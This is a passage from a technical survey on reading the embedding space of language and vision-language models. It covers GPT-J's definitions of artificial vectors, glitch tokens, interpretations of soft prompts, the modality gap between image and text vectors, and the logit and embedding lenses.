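The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the zone where the words lie. He tentatively called the pattern a primitive ontology and asked readers for an explanation. In 2024 he repeated the experiment on fifteen other open models from four families and got many of the same definitions.

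### Simpler explanations

Several readers replied that the narrow bands of distances are not evidence about language. In a random cloud with thousands of dimensions, the squared distance from any fixed point is a sum of thousands of terms, whose fluctuations mostly cancel. The commenter leogao drew points from a single 1,000-dimensional bell-shaped cloud centred at 3 on every axis. They all lie about 100 from the origin and about 32 from the centre. GPT-J's distances fit this pattern, since √(1.718² + 1²) is 1.99. mwatkins conceded the point.

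Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, noted that random vectors would not have such a large average. The average affects any comparison by cosine, because two GPT-J words whose deviations from it are at right angles still have a cosine of about 0.75 until the average is subtracted.

Joseph Miller raised layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length before each layer uses it, so the layers respond only to the vector's direction. Distance from the average then matters only through the angle it produces. A random point at distance 1 from the average points about 30° away from it, a point at distance 5 about 71° away, and a point at distance 500 almost exactly 90° away. So the bands may partly reflect how much a vector still resembles an average word. This also explains why mwatkins found no bands around the origin, since moving a point directly towards or away from the origin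 doesn't change its direction.

The angle can't explain everything, since it hardly changes beyond a distance of 10, while the definitions still go from varied to generic. The residual stream may explain this later change. Nothing rescales it, so the layers' additions may be too small to alter a vector of length 500.

mwatkins argued against the layer normalisation explanation by pointing out that GPT-J also produces "A person who is a member of a group" when there is nothing between the quotation marks. That prompt contains no artificial vector, so an unusual length can't be the cause. But the result counts at least as strongly against the idea of an ontology. If an empty slot produces the same definition as the centre of the cloud, the definition is probably GPT-J's default when the slot contains no usable information. The default also depends on the wording. The appendix of *Mapping the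 semantic void* reports that about 90% of the definitions near the average became "to be" or "to become" when the prompt was "According to the dictionary, '…' means".

The output also depends on how words are chosen. In the empty-quotes test, GPT-J took the most probable word at every step, which favours stock phrases. If each word in an eight-word phrase has a probability of 0.5, the whole phrase has a probability of only 0.4%, but a model that always takes the top choice will produce it every time. This could explain how a vague start such as "a person who is a member of" leads to something as specific as the clergy.

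### What remains of the GPT-J results

Specific definitions do cluster around trained vectors, a finding that holds despite these objections. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, mwatkins sampled 1,000 random points at the same distances from the average vector as real words. Nearly 94% of the definitions of these points fell under four stock themes, and group membership alone accounted for 63%. Hardly any named a specific thing, as the definitions of "broccoli" or "transistor" do. Definitions of points on a line between two words were somewhat more specific.

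He also took ten ordinary words, including "trumpet", "thief" and "DNA", and added random vectors of increasing length to them. Traces of the right definition remained even when the added vector had a length of 4.6, several times the word's own distance from the average. But when he moved the displaced points back to the word's original distance from the average, almost no trace of the definition remained at points more than 1 away from the word.

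Layer normalisation is a plausible reason. Suppose that the average, the word's deviation from it and the random vector are all at right angles to one another. After rescaling, the word's part is 0.20 of the displaced vector's length. Moving the point back reduces that to 0.11, because the average now makes up most of the vector. The outcome may therefore depend on how much of the vector's direction comes from the word, which ordinary distance measures poorly.

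These results are for random points, so they may not apply to image tokens, which come from a trained projector. They do show that a fluent definition is no evidence that a vector means anything, since GPT-J produces definitions even for points that correspond to no word.

### Glitch tokens

A row in the embedding table doesn't guarantee a meaning either. Researchers clustering GPT-J's word vectors found strange entries such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", many of them unusually close to the average of all the vectors in the table. GPT-J and several GPT-3 models often failed to repeat these strings when asked. The strings became known as glitch tokens.

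The accepted explanation is that these strings hardly ever occur in the training text. A token's input vector gets little useful training signal unless the token appears, so these vectors stayed close to their random starting values. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture", which closely resembles GPT-J's answers for random points.

This explanation is incomplete, because a vector that had stayed near the origin would lie about 1.7 from the average, and many glitch tokens lie much closer. Either the starting values were already offset from the origin, or training moved the whole table in one direction, including the rare tokens. In either case, glitch tokens have almost no learned content despite being in the vocabulary, unlike a good image token, which has learned content without being a vocabulary entry.

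### Soft prompts and their nearest words

Soft prompts resemble image tokens more than random points do, because they are trained to serve a purpose. A soft prompt is a short series of input vectors, often 20 or so, placed before the text. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model performs a task well, while the model's weights stay frozen. The first stage of LLaVA's training is similar, except that the projector computes new vectors for each picture, while a soft prompt is the same for every input.

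In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) looked up the words nearest to each vector in soft prompts they had trained for Google's T5 models. The five nearest words often belonged together, for example "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The words nearest to random vectors did not form such groups. The names of the answer classes also appeared among the neighbours. This means little when training started from those names, but it also happened when training started from random values. In one set of yes-or-no questions, about 20% were on nature and science, and prompts trained on that set often had "science" and "technology" as neighbours. But the neighbouring words made little sense when read in order.

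So a soft prompt's nearest words can reflect its task, but they don't have to. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to find prompts that solve one task while their nearest words spell out something unrelated. They trained the vectors p₁ … p_L for GPT-2 with the loss

task loss + γ · (1/L) Σ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token of a text chosen in advance. The second term keeps each vector near its assigned token, and γ was usually 0.01. For 62 texts, they used instructions for other tasks and random sentences, including a piece of computer code.

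| Task | Accuracy with no chosen text | Accuracy with an unrelated text | Overlap of nearest words with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

With one prompt, a model sorted news stories with 89% accuracy, although the words nearest to the prompt's vectors were an instruction to combine "Fact 1 and Fact 2". Holding the vectors near a correct description of the task worked no better than holding them near an unrelated text. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On film reviews, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short texts were harder to match, and when the text had only four tokens, its overlap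 with the nearest words stayed below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to the nearest-word rule, which divides the whole space into regions, one for each word. Every region contains infinitely many points, and a deep network can respond very differently to two points in the same region.

If the deviations of GPT-J's words from their average were all at right angles to one another, a vector would have to move about 15 units from a word in a random direction before another word became the nearest. Real words have close relatives, so the nearest word would change sooner, though perhaps only from "trumpet" to "trumpets". But the definitions in mwatkins's experiment had mostly faded at a distance of 4.6, so a vector's nearest word could still be "trumpet" after GPT-J had stopped defining it as one.

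The experiment shows that misleading neighbours are possible, but not that they are typical, because the researchers searched for them and started each search at the chosen text. In a prompt for the five-class film reviews, the nearest words still partly reflected the task: "passive sheep" turned into "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five classes. So for image tokens, correct nearest words need independent confirmation, because good performance is compatible with almost any neighbours.

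Ordinary soft prompts may not lie near words. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that these prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, and warned that comparing them directly with words may mislead. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried to train prompts for GPT-2 to be both readable and effective, and found a trade-off between the two. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that vectors outside the vocabulary can be very effective prompts even for untrained networks. An untrained network has not learned what any word means, so at least some soft prompts must work without using word meanings.

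### Asking a model to describe a soft prompt

Even if nearest words are unreliable, a model might still be able to put the vectors' content into words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) proposed InSPEcT, a method that takes the hidden vectors a soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them, at another layer, into a written request for a description of the task.

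In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that the result depends heavily on which two layers are chosen. The version of Llama 3.1 that they used has 1,024 possible combinations of layers, and most gave nonsense. They instead trained a second copy of the model as a translator, using thousands of soft prompts paired with descriptions of their tasks. For a new soft prompt that sorts sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator produced the names of all five instruments but added harp, cello and banjo. Across such sorting tasks, it recovered 80% of the class names, while InSPEcT recovered none.

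They then gave the descriptions to the model as ordinary instructions, which is a stricter test because a plausible but wrong description would fail it. On average, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The vectors clearly contain readable information about the task, but it is hard to know how much of the loss comes from the translator's errors and how much from information that has no short description.

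How a soft prompt was trained also affects whether a model can describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four vectors to make Google's Gemma 3 4B behave as if someone had told it to "Be concise." The words nearest to these vectors included "London" and the Korean for "became", all with cosines around 0.09. When asked what the vectors meant, the model gave muddled answers such as "Rewrite." When the vectors were instead trained inside frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", the model answered "Be concise." The two versions worked about equally well, removing 97% and 99% of the difference from the real instruction's effect.

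These results cover only a few prompts, and the descriptions weren't always so good. When the target was a dark literary style, the model suggested "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which is apt, but it also named authors and characters that don't seem to exist.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows why such descriptions need a control: their content may not come from the vectors. It trained soft prompts to help a vision-language model find objects in pictures. Asked directly, the model usually described the vectors as a space character, the token from which training had started. A longer procedure of describing and summarising produced a text prompt that scored 12.5 on the detection measure, compared with 14.7 for the best soft prompts. The procedure itself accounted for 12.2 of those 12.5 points. The soft prompt added only 0.3 on average, although it added 4.1 on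 aerial pictures.

### Whether the space around a word is smooth

Labelling a vector with its nearest word works best if the words are spread evenly, so that a small step in the space is a small change in meaning. Many researchers make a similar assumption, that the data lie near a manifold, which is a smooth surface, with any number of dimensions, that looks flat from close up. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the embedding tables of four text models.

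Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a flat surface with d dimensions, the count N grows as

N(r) ≈ C · rᵈ, so log N ≈ log C + d · log r

Doubling the radius doubles the number of points within it on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. On logarithmic axes, the count therefore follows a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The null hypothesis is that the neighbourhood is a manifold without sharp curvature. Robinson and colleagues reject it where the slope changes at a significance threshold of one in a thousand.

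They also test the looser hypothesis that the tokens form a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. For example, dots on a narrow strip of paper fill two dimensions up close but only one at distances greater than the strip's width. A significant rise in the slope contradicts this hypothesis too.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
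|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

A single irregular neighbourhood is enough to show that the whole table is not a smooth manifold, so the paper can have a sweeping title even though only about one token in a thousand fails the test. Without a correction for testing so many tokens, the threshold would produce about that proportion of failures by chance. The paper says that its p-values include this correction. Even if they didn't, the smallest p-value in each model would stay below 0.01 after being multiplied by the number of tokens. Each model therefore probably has some irregular tokens, but the exact numbers are less certain. Tokens that pass may also be irregular, since failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that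 it is true.

Some irregular tokens have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "wins" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral. Many others are word fragments. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but mostly different irregular tokens, so training must be part of the cause. The test can't distinguish a true break in the surface from very sharp curvature. Robinson and colleagues also chose the largest radius to test by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They predict that models will give less stable answers to prompts with irregular tokens, but they derived this from a theorem about typical transformers and did not measure it.

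For nearest-word labels, the dimensions matter more than the rejections. At GPT-2's median of 389, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the number of tokens inside it by about 48. The nearest token and the 48th nearest would be almost equally far away, and a small change to the vector, or a different measure of distance, could reorder them all. At a dimension of 14, the same increase in radius adds only 15% more tokens. How much a given gap in distance matters therefore varies from word to word, so no single cutoff for "close enough" suits the whole table. Robinson and colleagues likewise suspect that inner products, the basis of cosine similarity, may not convert vectors into tokens as reliably as people assume. They tested only text tokens, but labeling an image token with its nearest word relies on the same table.

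## Measurements of the distance between image and text vectors

A patch's nearest word can be misleading, so many researchers make a coarser comparison, between the region that image vectors occupy and the region that text vectors occupy. They call the separation between the two the modality gap. Researchers first described it in CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses, and later looked for it inside language models.

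### The gap between CLIP's two encoders

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for captions. Each encoder turns its whole input into a single vector of length 1. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the difference between the average image vector and the average caption vector:

Δ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

For 5,000 captioned photographs, this difference had a length of 0.82, and the two groups of vectors did not overlap. This separation is surprising because CLIP's training rewards a high cosine between a picture and its own caption.

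Part of the explanation is that an encoder's outputs all point in roughly the same direction, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. The average cosine between two outputs was 0.56 for a trained image classifier, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their average vector. An average cosine of 0.56 therefore means that the average vector has length 0.75, so the "cone" is a large offset that all the vectors share. Training does not cause the effect, since the average cosine was 0.99 in an untrained classifier. The effect appeared even when the inputs were random noise, but it was weak in networks without nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Each of 25 random sets of starting weights produced a different cone, so the outputs of two encoders are already apart before training.

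The rest of the explanation lies in the contrastive loss. For picture i it is

−log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and captions have an equivalent term. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine counts, and CLIP learned a value of 0.01. At that value, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a rival's is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. At a temperature of 1, it is only 1.05 times as probable. So at low temperatures the loss can be close to zero while every picture is far from its caption, as long as the wrong captions are slightly further away.

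To test how the loss affects the gap, Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other. This raised the loss at CLIP's own temperature but lowered it at higher temperatures. They also trained two new models. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. The other started with a gap of only 0.04, because they had rotated its text vectors, and still ended with 0.75. Training at a low temperature can therefore create a gap as well as preserve one.

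In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the difference between pictures and text by training two encoders, with the same starting weights, on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of outputs overlapped at the start but soon separated. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also finds that the gap persists without the other proposed causes, and suggests calling it a "contrastive gap". *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a gap of 0.88 after fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.01, and 0.007 after fine-tuning at a temperature of 1. Researchers still disagree about other causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several, including insufficient training and captions that contain less information than their pictures.

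Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why a gap can do so little harm. They prove that if the two groups start as tight, distant clusters, training first removes the variation along the line between them. Under a further condition on how pictures and captions match up, the loss then has no slope in that direction, and the groups stay apart. What remains is one constant vector g, at right angles to all the differences that matter for matching. By Pythagoras, adding it to a caption's position y gives

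‖x − (y + g)‖² = ‖x − y‖² + ‖g‖²

A gap of 0.82 adds 0.67 to every squared distance between an image and a caption. If the right caption was at a squared distance of 0.2 from the image and a wrong one at 0.5, the gap moves them to 0.87 and 1.17, and the right one is still closer. In this ideal case, closing the gap leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances of its vectors.

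Real models come close to the ideal case. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) found almost the same gap for every pair in two datasets. But Liang and colleagues showed that the match isn't perfect by changing the gap, which slightly changed CLIP's accuracy. A larger gap raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a smaller gap raised it from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images.

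### Why a gap inside a language model is different

The gap in CLIP is between the outputs of two networks with separate weights, and the training loss compares those outputs directly. A language model's loss does not compare image and text vectors directly, so no contrastive temperature keeps image and text tokens apart. A language model also has many more vectors to choose from when measuring the distance, since the text vectors can be rows of the embedding table or contextual vectors from any layer.

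LLaVA doesn't simply inherit CLIP's gap either. As Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, it uses patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, not the final image vector that CLIP compares with captions. The projector then adds a constant vector to every image token, and a suitable constant could make the average image token equal the average word vector. Any gap that remains at the input is there because closing it did not improve the model's answers enough for training to do so.

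### Distances in adapter-based models

Kim and colleagues measured how close image tokens are to words at the input. They built a LLaVA-style model on the language model Qwen2.5-3B and compared image tokens with every row of Qwen's embedding table. For most patches, the highest cosine similarity was about 0.1. The nearest entries were unrelated to the picture and included "_DM", "_status" and a pair of tab characters.

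If the table's roughly 150,000 rows were random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions, a patch's best match would have a cosine of about 0.1. Real word vectors are not random, so the comparison is rough, but a top cosine of 0.1 gives no reason to think that a patch lies near any particular word. The patch may still have content, since in the earlier toy example an offset alone gave the cat patch the wrong nearest word.

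In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) compared image and text vectors across the layers of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They kept the language models frozen and trained only the map from an encoder to the model. Some of their image, video and sound encoders had never been trained with text. For each example, they averaged the image tokens and the caption's text tokens separately and took the cosine between the two averages.

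Image and text vectors occupied separate cones throughout. In the residual stream, the cosine between them was about 0.1 in one set of Vicuna models and 0.15 in a variant of LLaVA-1.5. It was much higher inside a layer, at 0.45 and 0.58, and highest just after the attention step. Shukor and Cord conclude that each layer moves the two groups closer together, and call this implicit multimodal alignment. A simpler possibility is that the attention step adds much the same vector at every position, whatever the content, which would also raise the cosine, especially after averaging over hundreds of positions.

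They also tested whether the same weights process images and text. For each dataset, they scored every weight by its size and the strength of its inputs, and kept the top 50% or 70%. They then measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about pictures, and 0.65 between a set of questions about pictures and a set of captions without pictures. Random selections would have an overlap of 0.33 if each contained half the weights, and 0.54 if each contained 70%. Large weights also raise the overlap, because they get a high score for any input.

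Swapping the selections was a more convincing test. When Shukor and Cord ran a model on one task with just the weights selected for another, its performance fell only slightly, even when the two tasks had different kinds of input. So a model can process vectors in separate regions with largely the same weights.

Higher cosines between image and text vectors were associated with better task scores and fewer invented objects. But much of this evidence comes from successive checkpoints of one model, and training could improve all three without one causing another.

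Image tokens also changed less from layer to layer than text tokens did. *MoDES* (2025) found the same for the feed-forward steps of Kimi-VL, a model that sends each token through only some of its weights. Vector length may explain part of this, because the same update changes the direction of a longer vector less. Image tokens were longer than text tokens in Shukor and Cord's models, at least in the early layers. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to one of length 100 leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the original, compared with 0.71 when the original has length 10.

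Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, go further and argue that image tokens undergo "little to no transformation". In PaliGemma, an 18-layer model from Google, they copied vectors from layers 2–4 into the last three layers. Copying the image tokens changed the output probabilities by 0.20 on a standard measure of divergence, while copying the text tokens changed them by 34.23. But the text positions may already contain the relevant image information by the last three layers, in which case replacing the image vectors there would have little effect. Replacing the text vectors overwrites the position that produces the answer.

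Kim and colleagues trained models in which image tokens could not use information from one another inside the language model, although text could still use information from them. The average score on vision-centred tests fell from 39.3 to 24.9 in the 3-billion-parameter version and from 45.0 to 40.8 in the 7-billion version. These drops are hard to reconcile with the idea that image tokens are idle. Even if the tokens change by only small angles, those changes can matter a great deal for the answers.

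### The claim that a shared vocabulary removes the gap

The models so far had learned language before they received images. Two studies make opposite claims about models that use one vocabulary for text and image codes. According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, such models have no gap at any layer. They divide the distance between the averages by the typical spread within each group:

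Δ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖c_A − c_B‖ / √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / 2)

Here c_A and c_B are the average vectors of modalities A and B at layer l, and σ² is the variance within each modality. The division makes it possible to compare models whose vectors differ in length.

Their lemma concerns the embedding table. They assume that the rows for both modalities are random draws from the same bell-shaped distribution. The expected squared distance between the two averages is then

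d σ² (1/|V_A| + 1/|V_B|)

where d is the number of dimensions and |V_A| and |V_B| are the sizes of the two vocabularies. As the vocabularies grow, this goes to zero. Real vocabularies are large enough for the approximation to be good. With 2,048 dimensions, 150,000 text tokens and 15,625 tokens of the other kind, the averages would be 0.38σ apart, while a typical token lies 45σ from its group's average.

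The assumption of a shared distribution already implies that the averages agree. It can hold when all the rows have random starting values, but training then changes the rows for text and for image codes in different ways. The formula also counts each row once, whereas an average over real text counts the row for "the" every time the word occurs. For adapter-based models, Li and colleagues assume the opposite, that the averages generally differ, so each half of the lemma largely assumes its own conclusion.

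Their theorem extends the lemma to every layer. It relies on Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function f can increase distances by at most some factor B:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ B ‖a − b‖

Li and colleagues argue that if two groups have the same average at the input, their averages must be equal after every layer. This assumes that the average of a layer's outputs equals its output for the average input, which is false for nonlinear layers. For example, the numbers −1 and 1 have the same average as 0 and 0. ReLU turns the first group into 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and leaves the second at 0. The averages are now different, even though ReLU never increases the distance between two points.

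The argument that adapter-based models keep their gap has a different flaw. Lipschitz continuity limits how much distances can grow, not how much they can shrink. A layer that sent every vector to the same point would satisfy the inequality and close the gap. Li and colleagues add that layers with residual connections keep distinct points distinct. But the averages of two groups of distinct points can still coincide, and even if they stayed apart, the gap between them could become arbitrarily small.

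Li and colleagues used DNA in their experiments because it consists of discrete symbols and needs no image tokenizer. They added 15,625 DNA tokens to Qwen3-1.7B, a text model, and compared it with three models that use a DNA encoder. The shared vocabulary gave a much smaller gap between DNA and text vectors, and the two sets overlapped almost completely in a plot of layer 14 of 28. However, they measured the gap after reducing the vectors to the two dimensions along which they varied most, so the measurement excludes any difference in the other 2,046 dimensions.

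The shared-vocabulary model also identified the disease in 99.3% of cases on a test of gene variants, compared with 88.4% for the best of the other models. The smaller gap may not be the reason, because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of their own model but made only a restricted update to at least one of the others. They leave images to future work.

### Separation in Chameleon and Emu3

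*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that Chameleon is the kind of model the theorem describes, trained with a single loss over one shared vocabulary. Yet Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Gate* that Chameleon's image and text vectors were more clearly separated than those of adapter-based models.

Serra and colleagues studied two sizes of Chameleon and a version of Emu3 that they had fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures. They call these models native because the models were trained on both text and images from the start and can generate both. They compared them with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which are all built on existing language models. Using 10,000 captioned photographs, they computed the median cosine between the hidden vectors for images and text at each layer. The median stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon. It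 fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3 and rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision.

They also clustered the vectors without using the image and text labels. In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster at every layer contained only image vectors or only text vectors, which gives a homogeneity score of 1. In LLaVA-OneVision, the score fell to about 0.6 in the later layers as the two kinds mixed. The other three models behaved like LLaVA-OneVision.

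These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' theorem, which is only about averages. A ring of points around a central cluster has the same average as the cluster without overlapping it. But *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) measured the difference between the averages in Chameleon and got nearly the same direction from separate halves of the data. If the averages were equal, the measured difference would be noise, and its direction would not replicate. The gap for images therefore remains even with a shared vocabulary. Intervening along this direction in the middle layers of the larger Chameleon also lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 33.6 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on a logic task by only 0.4.

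Serra and colleagues traced much of the image information that reaches Chameleon's text to a special token that marks the end of the image. In layers 2–6 of the smaller Chameleon, this token received 40–50% of the attention from text positions to the image. Of the positions that received a lot of attention, only this one carried information about what the picture showed. Pictures of the same animal had similar vectors there, while the image tokens gradually lost this property after layer 10.

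To test whether the models depend on the end-of-image token, the researchers blocked the text from attending to it. In a separate test, they blocked attention to all the image tokens but left that one available.

| Model | Task | Normal | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
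| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In Chameleon, the end-of-image token matters more than the 1,024 image tokens before it. Serra and colleagues describe Emu3 in the same way, but Emu3's scores on questions fell further without the image tokens than without the end-of-image token. Emu3 therefore relies less exclusively on that one token than Chameleon does.

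They also copied the end-of-image vector from a picture of one animal into the model's processing of a picture of another. This made the first animal more probable than the second in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon, then, an image patch's own position may not show what the model will tell the user about the picture.

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: generating images as well as text, training on both from scratch, and using an image tokenizer that records local detail more than meaning. Generating images can't be enough on its own, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but don't show the pattern. The other two causes occur together in Chameleon and Emu3, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Apertus 1.5, which added image codes to an existing text vocabulary, might help separate them.

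When the researchers blocked the end-of-image token during a short fine-tuning run, the models learned to pass the information through other positions, so the bottleneck is not permanent. The bottleneck finding also may not extend to natively multimodal models without image codes, such as Gemma 4.

### Distance and content

The gap matters when someone ranks images and texts in one list. *Fill the Gap* (2025) reports that, with several popular encoders, searching a mixed collection returns items of the same type as the query first, whether the query is an image or a text. The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model picks the right text for an image. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that CLIP's choice depends on how the candidate texts score relative to one another. Moving the average image and text vectors closer together can worsen that ranking.

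A high cosine can be just as misleading, because an offset that all the vectors share raises it regardless of their content, as with GPT-J's word vectors. A shared offset might also explain the rise in LLaVA-OneVision. One way to test this is to compare each picture with its own caption and with the captions of other pictures. A shared offset raises both cosines equally, so any difference between them must come from content.

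Subtracting the average from each group of vectors, image and text, removes the constant offset between the groups, but other differences remain. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) measures the distance between the averages separately from the mismatch left after centring, and finds that this mismatch limits how well image and text vectors can replace each other. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also finds that matching the averages does not merge the two distributions.

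Deleting the coordinates that differ most between the groups is riskier still. In CLIP, a few coordinates are enough to separate images from text almost perfectly, according to *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), which illustrates the danger with three vectors:

| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Image | (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Matching text | (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) |
| Wrong text | (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45) |

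The matching text has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the image, and the wrong text has 0.975. Removing the large first coordinate, which looks like just an offset, lowers these to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong text is closer. Removing the second coordinate as well makes the matching text closer again. The nearest text can therefore depend on which coordinates a researcher treats as part of the gap.

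## Reading image tokens through the model's own vocabulary

Researchers label individual image tokens with the two matrices that a language model already has for words, because the distance between two groups of vectors doesn't show what any one token encodes. The embedding lens finds the rows of the embedding table most similar to a token's vector. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the vector as if the model ended at that layer. The embedding lens finds some correct words at the input, whereas under the logit lens, image tokens seem to turn into words only in the later layers. The logit lens results led to the common view that the language model translates pictures into language, so that view came partly from the choice of lens.

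### Two ways to look up a vector

For a hidden vector h, the embedding lens gives text token j the score cos(h, eⱼ), the cosine similarity between h and the token's row eⱼ in the embedding table. The labels are the few tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens, which *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes out for image tokens, computes

p(j | h) = exp(uⱼ · h) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · h)

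where uⱼ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Even if a model used one matrix for both jobs, the two lenses could disagree, because a dot product favours long vectors and a cosine doesn't. For h = (1, 1), a word at (1, 1) has a cosine of 1 and a word at (4, 0) has 0.71, but their dot products with h are 2 and 4.

The embedding lens assumes that a vector is still in the coordinates of the model's input word embeddings. The logit lens assumes that the vector is already in the coordinates of the last layer and that its content takes the form of a prediction.

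The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about the text-only model GPT-2. After the words "GPT-3, an", the early guesses for the next word included "enormous". The post explains that such readings make sense because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, so the vector tends to change in small steps within one set of coordinates. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then return nonsense. Something like this may happen in practice, since *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the text models BLOOM and GPT Neo.

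In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that logit lens readings from the early layers almost never looked like the input word, even though the model uses the same matrix for input and output. The input word had often dropped to a rank in the hundreds or thousands. So if the logit lens returns nonsense for an image token at layer 3, that token may be just as word-like as a text token at the same depth.

Kim and colleagues read the same image tokens at the input and output of their LLaVA-style model. At the input, the embedding lens gave the unrelated strings described earlier, such as "_status". At the output, the unembedding matrix gave "tail" and "belly" for patches that show those parts of a cat, and "guitar" and "helmets" in another picture. They conclude that the language model gradually translates the image tokens into text. The examples are favourable, since they chose the patches and showed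 two of the top three words for each. The comparison also changes both the layer and the lens, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from each.

### Unreadable prefixes and a horse neuron

The idea that image vectors can't be read as words at the input goes back to *ClipCap*, by Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021). Their system converts CLIP's single vector for a picture into ten vectors, called the prefix, which GPT-2 receives before it writes a caption. They used cosine similarity to find the word nearest to each prefix vector.

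Mokady and colleagues trained two versions of their captioning model. In one, they trained GPT-2 along with a simple perceptron that produced the prefix, and the words nearest to the prefix vectors included relevant ones such as "motorcycle". In the other, they froze GPT-2 and trained a small transformer to produce the prefix. The nearest words were then essentially unreadable, and many of the vectors were the same for different pictures. The researchers think this prefix also had to steer the frozen model towards writing captions, as a soft prompt does.

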